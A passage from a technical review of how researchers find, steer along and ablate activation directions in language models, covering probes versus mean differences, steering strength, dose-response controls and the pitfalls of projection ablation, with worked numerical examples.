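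Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, Guo and colleagues found that the regression slopes were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the gradient-based effects. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. More prompts of the same kind would not necessarily help, because two networks can give identical outputs on every activation that natural prompts produce and still respond differently to an edit along a direction in which those activations never vary. The gradient gives the response to small edits and takes one backward pass per prompt, so it makes sense to compute w·∇F before running a long series of edits.

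### Directions for measuring and for intervening

The direction with the largest effect may also change things that should stay the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) analyse this problem for the last step of a language model, where the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

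Some pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", differ only in grammatical or natural gender. If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the other differences all point in the same direction g, then g is the direction to use for measuring gender. Given that the next word is "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of λ·g.

The direction for intervening, d, must make "queen" more likely relative to "king" when added to λ, without also making French words more likely relative to their English translations. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. They show that d must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the measuring direction of every concept that is causally separable from gender. So d depends on those other concepts as well as on gender.

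For example, suppose that the measuring direction is g = (1, 1) for gender and (0, 1) for language. Adding g to λ raises the gender reading by 2 but also raises the language reading by 1. Adding d = (1, 0) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged, so d is the direction for intervening. The trade-off is that a step along d affects gender less than a step of the same length along g, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" increase fastest along g.

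The two directions become the same object under a different inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product of a and b is aᵀb. Park and colleagues instead use aᵀMb, where the matrix M makes the measuring directions of separable concepts perpendicular, and prove that d is then Mg, up to scale. In the toy case, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) works because it turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). For a real model, they estimate M as the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's word vectors.

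They tested this on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the direction for intervening on gender made "queen" the most likely, and at a strength of 0.3 "king" was no longer among the top five words. In the same kind of context, the gender direction did not change the odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalisation.

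These results cover only the final vectors. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most probes are, to later work. Other choices of M are also possible, and they give no principle for preferring theirs. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the perpendicular pattern Park and colleagues offer as evidence appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This weakens the evidence for their particular M, but the distinction between measuring and intervening follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on that evidence.

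One fixed direction may not be enough to intervene on some systems. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models that control robots. It lets the steering direction depend on the robot's current state, because the same change in action can have different physical results in different states.

### Probe weights, mean differences and learned subspaces

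Experiments on truthfulness gave early evidence that mean differences can work better than probe weights for changing behaviour. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to find the attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers, then shifted those heads' activations along the mean difference. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting along the probe's weights worked substantially worse. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that mean differences generalised about as well as other probes at classifying statements as true or false, but had larger causal effects on the model's outputs.

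Comparisons of this kind can be unfair, because a direction may seem better only because the push along it disturbs the whole model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by comparing directions at the strength where each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. They also tested a continuous range of directions,

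w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, S is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is now a number the researcher sets. When λ is small, the formula adjusts the mean difference for the covariance, much as a probe does. When λ is very large, S hardly matters and the result is the mean difference itself. In the two-coordinate example, w(λ) is proportional to (σ² + λ, −σ²), which turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows.

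In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had λ close to the average variance per dimension. Their AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions had λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which put them much closer to the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was. For truthfulness, the direction with λ near the average variance had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

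A simple calculation explains most of this. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the behaviour. They then predicted the steering effect from the angle between the push and the mean difference, and from the strength allowed by the side-effect limit. The predictions followed the measured curves closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The mean difference is not always best, though. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference when both were tested on another set.

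Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula rather than training logistic probes, but the same issue arises with trained probes. If the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as the formula with λ at zero. With a finite sample, the direction also depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

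Emneby and colleagues show why the penalty matters for least-squares probes. Describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which they vary independently. The weight on each component is then

(covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

where n is now the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 8,000 examples. A component unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance. If the component has a standard deviation of 0.01, this alone typically gives it a weight of about 1.1 when there is no penalty, against 0.01 for an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 1. Quiet, irrelevant components can therefore dominate the probe. With a penalty of 10,000, the typical weight on the quiet component falls to about 0.0001.

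The second birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B, which decoded worse but had a causal effect, was trained with this penalty. Its direction was 26° from the one that distributed alignment search (DAS) found by training directly on the results of swaps, while the direction of the probe trained without the penalty was 85° away. Swaps worked best with an intermediate penalty, as in the sentiment experiments.

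Testing the probe on held-out data does not reliably reveal the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the penalised one and still had almost no causal effect. The small covariances it relied on were real features of the data, but the network didn't use them.

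Probe weights can also be unstable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar results. Their typical cosine similarity was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, against 0.99 for the mean difference, so the paper built its directions from means. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix (Σw = c) gave equally stable directions. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same conversion in brain imaging because a classifier's weights may reflect correlations among its inputs rather than the sources of the signal.

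The mean difference is a poor choice of direction when the two classes differ in something besides the variable. If harmful requests in the training set are longer on average, the mean difference includes length, and an edit along it changes length as well as harmfulness. A probe can sometimes do better, since it can give less weight to length if length varies enough within each class. The same problem affects directions for refusal and sycophancy, among others. The mean difference works in the two-coordinate example only because the noise is independent of z.

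Logistic regression and the difference in means sometimes give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two directions for compassion had average cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 in two models. For honesty, the similarity was 0.80 in the model where the two groups overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such harder cases because it finds the direction that best separates the groups. That is a good reason to use it as a detector, but the evidence on truthfulness gives no reason to expect its direction to steer better.

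DAS avoids the mismatch between reading and influence by choosing the direction for its causal effect, but this makes success much less surprising. Suppose a researcher believes that, in the network whose output is n, the output falls by 1 when z rises from −1 to +1. If DAS searches for a direction that fits this belief, it will find the probe direction, where every swap gives the predicted result even though the belief is false. With hundreds of dimensions to search, there are many more ways to find a direction that works for the wrong reason. A learned direction is therefore most useful as a comparison for the probe direction. If swaps along the learned direction work and swaps along the probe direction at the same site don't, the site can affect the behaviour and the failure is probably due to the choice of probe direction.

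Probe quality still matters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions meant to predict when a model flips its answer. Ablating two directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest direction predicted flips to a statistically significant degree. Three directions from three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a failed edit means little if the direction barely predicts the variable.

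### Choosing the site

A site is a particular layer, token position and tensor, and the probe has to read the same tensor that the edit changes. A mismatch is easy to introduce and produces no error message. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives examples from two architectures. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each block returns its update and the running residual stream separately. A researcher who saves only the residual stream is reading it from one block earlier, and the difference can be over 90% of the vector's length near either end of the model. In GPT-NeoX models, the last saved hidden state has already been through the final normalisation, while an edit to the last block changes the vector before normalisation.

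The probe should also read the same text that is used for steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained the review's first 24 words and the start of a closing sentence. When the probe read the steering prompt, at the position where steering began, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the other.

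Another common mistake is to fit the probe on standardised data, where each entry has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation, and then use the probe's weights on ordinary activations without converting them. To convert them, the researcher must divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the fitted weights are 1 and 0.1. The weights for ordinary activations are then 0.1 and 1, so the direction points almost entirely along the entry that hardly varies. A mean difference computed from standardised data is a movement of the activation rather than a set of weights, so each of its entries must instead be multiplied by the standard deviation.

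Even after a correct conversion, an edit may be too small to test anything if the activations have only a small component along the probe direction. Jiang divides the size of the activations' component along the probe direction by its size along random directions, and interprets a single-direction ablation only if the ratio is at least three. The ratio averaged 1.0 in a pretrained Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Ablating the direction barely reduced the model's accuracy, but this would probably have happened even if the direction had mattered.

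Probe accuracy often reaches its maximum at several layers, and the choice among them can decide the result. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply brackets were nested, and probes on these models scored exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers. In a four-layer Mamba, the best layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Ablation removed 12–14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging these results would make a difference between layers look like a difference between trained models. Jiang takes the earliest layer within 0.5 percentage points of the best accuracy. Any fixed rule would prevent this confusion if the researcher adopts it before seeing the effects of the edits.

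The layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to edit. In Pythia-160M, a small transformer fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe reached 98.8% accuracy at layer 11, but ablation had its largest effect at layer 7, where it reduced the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. The gap was even clearer in a pretrained Mamba model, where ablation reduced accuracy by less than 1 point at layer 23, the probe's best layer, and by 46 points at layer 19. Testing only the probe's best layer would have produced a false negative.

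A researcher can avoid this by testing several layers, or by choosing the layer from the effects of edits, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth years. But the best of many combinations can look good by chance. Suppose 100 directions have no effect, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest measured effect will be about 5 points on average.

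Fitting directions, choosing among them and testing the chosen one should each use separate data. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best steering direction on one held-out set, then required it to beat the mean difference by at least 10% on another. In one model, an intermediate direction for truthfulness beat it by 9.6%, which they counted as a failure because they had fixed the threshold in advance. If there is only one candidate, two sets are enough. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for whether an answer is correct on 200 questions and measured its effect on 617 others. Prompts made from the same question should always go into the same set, since otherwise the test contains near-copies of the examples used to fit the direction.

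## Adding the direction: does pushing along it change behaviour?

Once a researcher has a direction, a site and separate test data, the simplest causal test is steering, which needs no second input and little computation. But the result depends heavily on how strongly they steer, how they measure the behaviour and which prompts they use, so one steered output at one strength is very weak evidence that the direction causes the behaviour.

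### Setting the strength

Raw steering strengths are not comparable between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Alibaba's Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris by adding a mean difference without rescaling it. Its length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. With this method, steering seemed to work increasingly well as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers set the strength as a share of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, they found no significant trend, though their data could not rule out a moderate rise.

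The rule they recommend is

h′ = h + c·N·w,

where N is the typical length of an activation at the site and c is the chosen share. If N is 80, c = 0.15 gives a push of length 12. Published values vary a lot. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tried eight values from 0.05 to 0.5. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aimed for about 0.15, and a somewhat weaker push had no measurable effect. Wu and colleagues went as far as 8, which makes the push eight times as long as the activation.

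Pushes that are the same fraction of the activation's length don't always have the same effect. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push grew with the activation's length, so the same setting pushed about 2.5 times as far at layer 24 of one model as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent.

Another useful measure of a push is its size relative to the gap between the two classes' average readings. If harmful requests have an average reading of 6 and harmless ones 1, a push of 5 gives a harmless request the reading of a typical harmful one, while a push of 50 gives it a reading that no prompt produces. In the Qwen3 models, this gap, the length of the mean difference, was 12–27% of the activation's length, so a strength of c = 1 moved activations roughly four to eight times that far.

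### Both signs and the dose-response curve

The researcher then repeats the test at several strengths in both directions, say c = −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and plots the behaviour against c. If pushing along w raises refusal, this dose-response curve should rise from negative c, through the unsteered value at c = 0, to positive c. It usually stops rising at some point. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of a positive push peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell, as stronger pushes damaged the model's output, so a test with only one very strong push could have missed the effect.

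Testing both signs separates the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the model. For example, suppose a model refuses 30% of requests when unsteered, 45% after a push of +a and 40% after a push of −a. Of the 15-point rise after the positive push, only 2.5 points (half the difference between the two pushes) depend on the sign. The other 12.5 points (the average of the two pushes minus the unsteered rate) don't.

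An uneven curve can still reflect a real effect. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* steered fiction between calm and stormy prose, and found it easier to push calm passages towards storm than stormy ones towards calm. The curve can also be uneven because the behaviour is already near its limit on one side. For example, a model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests can hardly refuse more.

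### Random directions and coherent text

Matched random controls show whether w matters or whether any push of the same length would have the same effect. This test is weak with only a few controls. With five random directions, a direction that is no different from random would still have a larger effect than all of them one time in six. With 19, the chance falls to one in 20.

Wu and colleagues add a stricter control by pairing each concept with another, such as Paris with Tokyo. Adding the Paris direction must raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, adding the Tokyo direction must lower it, and adding random directions must not raise it. A direction that only makes the model mention cities in general would fail this test.

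Strong pushes can also produce gibberish, which can be mistaken for success if a classifier counts every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. Researchers therefore often have another language model score the text's fluency. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, combine scores for fluency and for the concept with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18 but an ordinary average of 0.5. The combined score is convenient for choosing a strength, but separate curves for fluency and the concept are more informative because they show whether a poor result came from a weak effect or from bad text.

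### What a successful push shows

If the measure of behaviour rises with the strength of the push, random directions have almost no effect and the text stays fluent, the researcher can say that adding w at this site, over this range of strengths, changes that measure on these prompts. This doesn't yet show that the model normally uses w, or even that adding w works through the variable the probe reads.

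Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show how pushing along a direction can change behaviour through something other than the direction's intended meaning. They built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A push towards "expected" raised the score of C, as intended. They then reassigned the letters but kept the directions fixed. If a direction carried the meaning, the push should favour whichever letter now stood for "expected".

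Across four models, pushing along the direction mostly kept favouring the old letters after the lettering changed. Under the original lettering, the push changed the log-likelihood difference by 4.63. Under the five other letterings, its effect on the old letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, but its effect on the meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the push followed the meanings better than the letters.

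Most of the direction's effect on the letters came from a small part of it. Gao and colleagues identified the subspace in which movement changes the letters' scores fastest. The part of the direction inside that subspace had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect. A direction built entirely from the gradients of the letters' scores had about twice the effect of the original. It is therefore fairly easy to change an output by pushing along any direction the output is sensitive to, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the variable.

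The effect of adding a direction can also depend on the test's format. In two Llama-2 chat models, adding a published refusal direction increased refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in open-ended answers. Adding a sycophancy direction did not increase sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but did in open-ended answers, so a claim about how a chatbot talks to users needs to be tested on open-ended answers.

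Even if pushing along w changes the free text a model writes, the model's ordinary answers may not depend on the reading along w, as the two-coordinate example showed.

### When the same push helps on one input and hurts on another

An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. If a push raises a score by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is a gain of 1.

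In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and opinions. They steered two chat models at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the mean difference. For each question, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that showed the trait, and fitted a straight line to this difference against steering strength. On several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so the push made the trait less likely on those questions.

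Part of the variation came from the answer format. Whether the answer showing the trait was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", often predicted how well the push worked. Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when building the directions, so balancing the training data is not enough to prevent this.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering with a mean difference is more reliable, and has the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs, when the activation differences within individual training pairs point in similar directions. Checking this takes almost no extra compute, because computing the mean difference already requires the activations of every pair.

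### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva explain why the same push varies so much. They measure a concept by the total probability of a set of tokens, for example "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. The Jacobian J contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each entry of the activation, so a small push v changes the scores by about Jv. Converting scores to probabilities then gives

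change in concept probability ≈ Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation weight each token by its probability under p.

The capacity factor, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the tokens' scores relative to one another. Responsiveness, σ(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is largest at P = 0.5 and near zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), is how closely the score changes track which tokens belong to the concept.

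For example, suppose the concept is refusal, its only token is "cannot", and the next-token probabilities are 0.2 for "cannot", 0.5 for "Sure" and 0.3 for "Here". In the last row of the table, the starting probability of "cannot" is 0.001 instead.

| Effect of the push on the scores | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" rises by 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
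| All three rise by 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| "Sure" rises by 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| "cannot" rises by 1, starting from P = 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.001 |

The formula is accurate only for small pushes. In the first row, the actual rise is 0.20.

Shafran and Geva tested how much each factor matters in practice, using 50 concepts in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). In 16,000 passages of web text, they pushed along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight positions and measured the concept's probability at the end. They counted a factor as high in its top quarter of cases and low in its bottom quarter. The effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low, and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely.

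Some of this follows from the mathematics, since a product is small when one factor is small. Experiments show that the formula still works for pushes of practical size, and that unfavourable contexts are common. Exactly one factor was low in 26–31% of the cases compared. The measure also covers only the concept's own vocabulary, so it would miss a refusal phrased in unexpected words.

Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that best promotes a concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept at most about 40% of its alignment in another. A single fixed direction is therefore a compromise between contexts, and in some of them it will point the wrong way. This helps to explain the reversals that Tan and colleagues found.

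The effect of pushing also depends on position, for the same reason. In one prompt, box A was blue, box B was green, and the question was the colour of box A. The researchers pushed towards "green". The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the predicted effect on the answer.

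### Probes restricted to influential directions

Capacity was concentrated in a few dimensions. The output was typically sensitive to movement along the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. The directions found by ordinary probes had only 38% more capacity than random ones, compared with 90% more for mean differences.

Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", which could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. They scored steering by the harmonic mean of concept and fluency scores, and chose each steering strength on separate prompts. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

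This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that don't affect the output. The restriction doesn't guarantee the desired result, because capacity measures any change to the output, whether or not it relates to the concept. But causal probes often performed about as well as plain mean differences, so they may offer little advantage for steering alone. They are more useful for testing the causal role of a direction that is still an accurate probe.

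### Using causal mediation to choose where to steer

A behaviour such as writing in verse extends over a whole response, so the probability of the next token is a poor measure of it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose the place to steer by its effect on complete responses. They start with two prompts that ask the same question, one in prose and one in verse, and the model's answer to each. They then run the prose prompt but replace the output of one attention head with the output it has on the verse prompt. The head's score is

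log π(verse answer) − log π(prose answer),

where π is the probability of an answer in this patched run. They rank the heads by their average score over 50 such pairs and steer the highest-ranked ones.

The method was tested on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models, with three ways of steering. Its average success was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.27 for random heads. A version that uses less compute, by estimating the scores from gradients, also averaged 0.40.

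These averages cover 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, so they show how well each way of selecting heads works across many settings rather than at its best. Selecting heads by probe accuracy worked better in some cases, and on some tasks steering every head worked equally well. Causal mediation is probably most useful when the researcher wants to edit few components.

### A readable variable that steering failed to use

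In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether Google's Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between a gain or loss that is still open and one that is already settled, and whether it uses that difference when choosing how much to bet. The distinction comes from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open and less after one that is settled.

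They computed a mean-difference direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled version had the higher reading 91% of the time on new pairs of the same kind, and 81% of the time on the casino and investment prompts used in the steering test. The variable was therefore readable on both sets, though less clearly on the steering prompts.

In the steering test, the model answered 648 prompts with a bet from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. Adding the direction at the last token, with strengths of −50, 50, 75, 100 and 150, raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one, but the median change was always zero. At ±50, the average rise across the two signs was about 10 francs, and half the difference between them was about −2 francs, so there is little evidence that the effect depends on whether the direction is added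 or subtracted.

Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but has no connection to the model's choice of numbers. They argue that the push wasn't simply too weak, because a negative push should at least have moved the bets the other way. This argument isn't convincing, since a push too weak to matter would produce only noise, whether it was positive or negative.

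The strengths were also modest. On the steering prompts, the average gap in readings between the open and settled versions was 137. If this gap was measured along the same unit-length direction as the steering strengths, the pushes of ±50 were only about a third of its size. Only the push of 150 was larger than the gap, and there was no matching push of −150.

The positive control is inconclusive. When asked to label each case as open or settled, the model chose "settled" 12.0% of the time at −100, 14.0% when unsteered and 19.8% at +100. The percentages rise in the expected order, but the effect is small, and this test used a slightly different direction and repeated the instructions in some prompts. The unsteered runs provide better evidence against a causal role, because within matched pairs a larger gap in readings did not go with a larger difference in bets (correlation 0.07).

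Walsh and Barkett leave open whether adding the direction at another layer, at more token positions or at several layers together would work. The direction may also track a broad contrast between open and closed situations rather than anything relevant to risk. About a quarter of the prompts at each steering strength gave no usable comparison because steering disrupted the format of some answers.

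### Reading a null result

If steering has no effect, the site may be wrong. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) excluded layer 29 of a 34-layer model because steering there had little effect on the text, with only five layers left to process the change. Yet Wu and colleagues got their best results nearly as late, about 80% of the way through their models. The two groups measured different things, the style of whole responses and the probability of particular words, so a good layer for one measure may be poor for another. As with swaps, if another direction at the same site, such as one computed from gradients, changes the behaviour, the site is not the problem.

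If pushing along the direction doesn't produce the expected change in behaviour, the push may be too small. The researcher can try larger pushes both ways along the direction until the text starts to degrade. If the push already exceeds the natural gap between the classes and the text is breaking down, too small a push is no longer a plausible explanation.

A researcher who counts only final answers can easily miss a floor effect. Suppose a push raises the log-odds of refusal by 1. A refusal rate of 50% becomes 73%, but a rate of 1% becomes only 2.7%, a change that a test on 100 prompts would probably not detect. The researcher can address this by measuring the scores of the possible answers or by adding prompts on which the model is undecided. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, while the text stayed fluent, 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely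 2.5%. The same problem could partly explain the median of zero in the betting experiment, because a model can keep giving the same round number while its probabilities shift.

Effects on different prompts may also cancel, so results for single prompts are worth inspecting. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into four groups. In the largest group, which contained 30–90% of the failures, the activation had a negative reading along the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept on those prompts. But it could also mean that the model encodes the opposite value, in which case a larger push might work. In another 10–27% of failures, the activation was highly sensitive to perturbations, and steering had almost no useful effect.

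After these checks, a null result is evidence that w has little influence on the behaviour at that site. It is most useful when reported as an upper limit on the size of the effect, such as "a push across the full gap between the classes changes the refusal rate by less than 2 points". A median of zero doesn't provide such a limit, so the researcher also needs a confidence interval.

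## Removing the direction: does the behaviour depend on it?

Steering can't show whether a model's ordinary answers depend on a direction, so researchers also remove the direction with projection ablation. If the model still refuses harmful requests without the direction, for example, its refusals apparently didn't depend on it. But removing one direction does not necessarily remove the variable the probe reads.

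### Running the test

The edit replaces h with h − (w·h)w and has no strength parameter. The researcher runs held-out prompts on which the behaviour normally occurs, for example 200 harmful requests of which the model refuses 90%, with and without the edit. They repeat this with random directions at the same site, and check that the edited model still answers harmless prompts normally.

Researchers usually take a large drop, say from 90% to 20%, as evidence that the behaviour depends on what the probe reads, and a near-zero drop as evidence that it doesn't. A small drop needs a confidence interval before it counts as near zero. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a drop from 90% to 87% on 200 prompts has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the true drop could be as large as about 9 points.

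The result also depends on where the researcher applies the edit. Suppose the reading is 6 at layer 12, ablation there sets it to 0, and the next four layers add 4 along w as they normally do. From layer 16 on, the reading is 4, which may be enough for a refusal. Ablating w at every layer and token position stops later layers from restoring the reading. A drop in refusals then shows that the behaviour depends on w somewhere in the model, but not where. This edit also deletes anything else that any layer writes along w.

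### Zero is also a value

Projection ablation sets the reading to zero, which need not be a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how far such an edit goes. They apply it to single neurons, but it works for any reading. Take two matched prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Let a be the reading on the prompt we run, a′ the reading on its partner, and m the midpoint between them. An edit that sets the reading to v has the dose

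λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the reading alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

| Harmful reading | Harmless reading | Dose of ablation on the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 16 | 11 | −5.4 |

Ablation puts the reading at the neutral midpoint only in the top row. In the other rows, it gives a harmful request a lower reading than its harmless partner has. If refusals then drop, the model may be responding to a strong "harmless" signal rather than to the lack of a signal. A refitted probe cannot reveal this, because adding the same constant to every reading doesn't affect how well a new probe can separate the classes.

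The researcher can avoid the problem by setting the reading w·h to the midpoint m, with the edit h + (m − w·h)w. Using one average over a balanced dataset is less exact. Ahmad and colleagues found that this was neutral on average but gave large doses to pairs whose two readings were close together.

### Directions that steer but do not suppress

One position in the 2026 debate is that a direction can be said to cause a behaviour only if removing it shows that the model needs it. Detecting and steering the behaviour are not enough on this view, and most probe studies lack the removal test. Tests on refusal and sycophancy in four model families give this position some support. Every direction could steer the behaviour, but removing it often failed to suppress the behaviour, and the kind of direction that failed varied with the model and behaviour. For refusal in Gemma-2, ablating a logistic-regression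 direction reduced refusals, while ablating the mean difference raised them by 3 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the mean difference worked, while ablating the logistic-regression direction had no effect.

The proposed explanation for the mean difference's failures is that it had picked up a confound. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when it is 1. The second entry is prompt length, scaled so that it averages 5 for the harmful requests in the fitting set and 0 for the harmless ones. The mean difference is then (1, 5), which is mostly length. Ablating it turns a short harmful request, (1, 0), into (0.96, −0.19), so the model still refuses. But it turns a harmful request of typical length, (1, 5), into (0, 0), so the model no longer refuses. Whether removal works therefore depends on how strongly length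 correlates with harm in the test prompts.

In Gemma-2, removing the largest direction of variation within each class before computing the mean difference turned the 3-point rise in refusals into a 17-point fall. This is good evidence for a confound in that case. The proposed rule for when to make the correction is less secure, because its threshold was chosen from the same results used to test it.

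The position is also too strong when removing the direction does change the behaviour. In the two-coordinate network whose output was pure noise, ablating the probe direction changed the output even though z had no effect on it.

### Removing one copy of the information

Jiang objects that ablating a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place. This objection applies to both successful and failed removals. Suppose an activation contains a yes-or-no variable twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first entry. Ablation gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can read y perfectly from the second entry.

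| Entry that later layers use | Behaviour after ablation | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fails | Perfect |
| Second | Unchanged | Perfect |

In both cases y is still in the activation, so neither result shows whether the model could do the task without it.

The refit check detects this. The researcher trains a new probe on the ablated activations, at the same site and in the same way, and sees whether its accuracy falls to chance. In Jiang's small models it almost never did. On the bracket task, a new probe on a transformer's first layer was 100% accurate before and after ablation. On the odd-or-even task (parity), probe accuracy in a Mamba model went from 98.7% to 98.8%. In 58 of 60 trained models, probe accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. Yet on the bracket task, the same ablation reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third.

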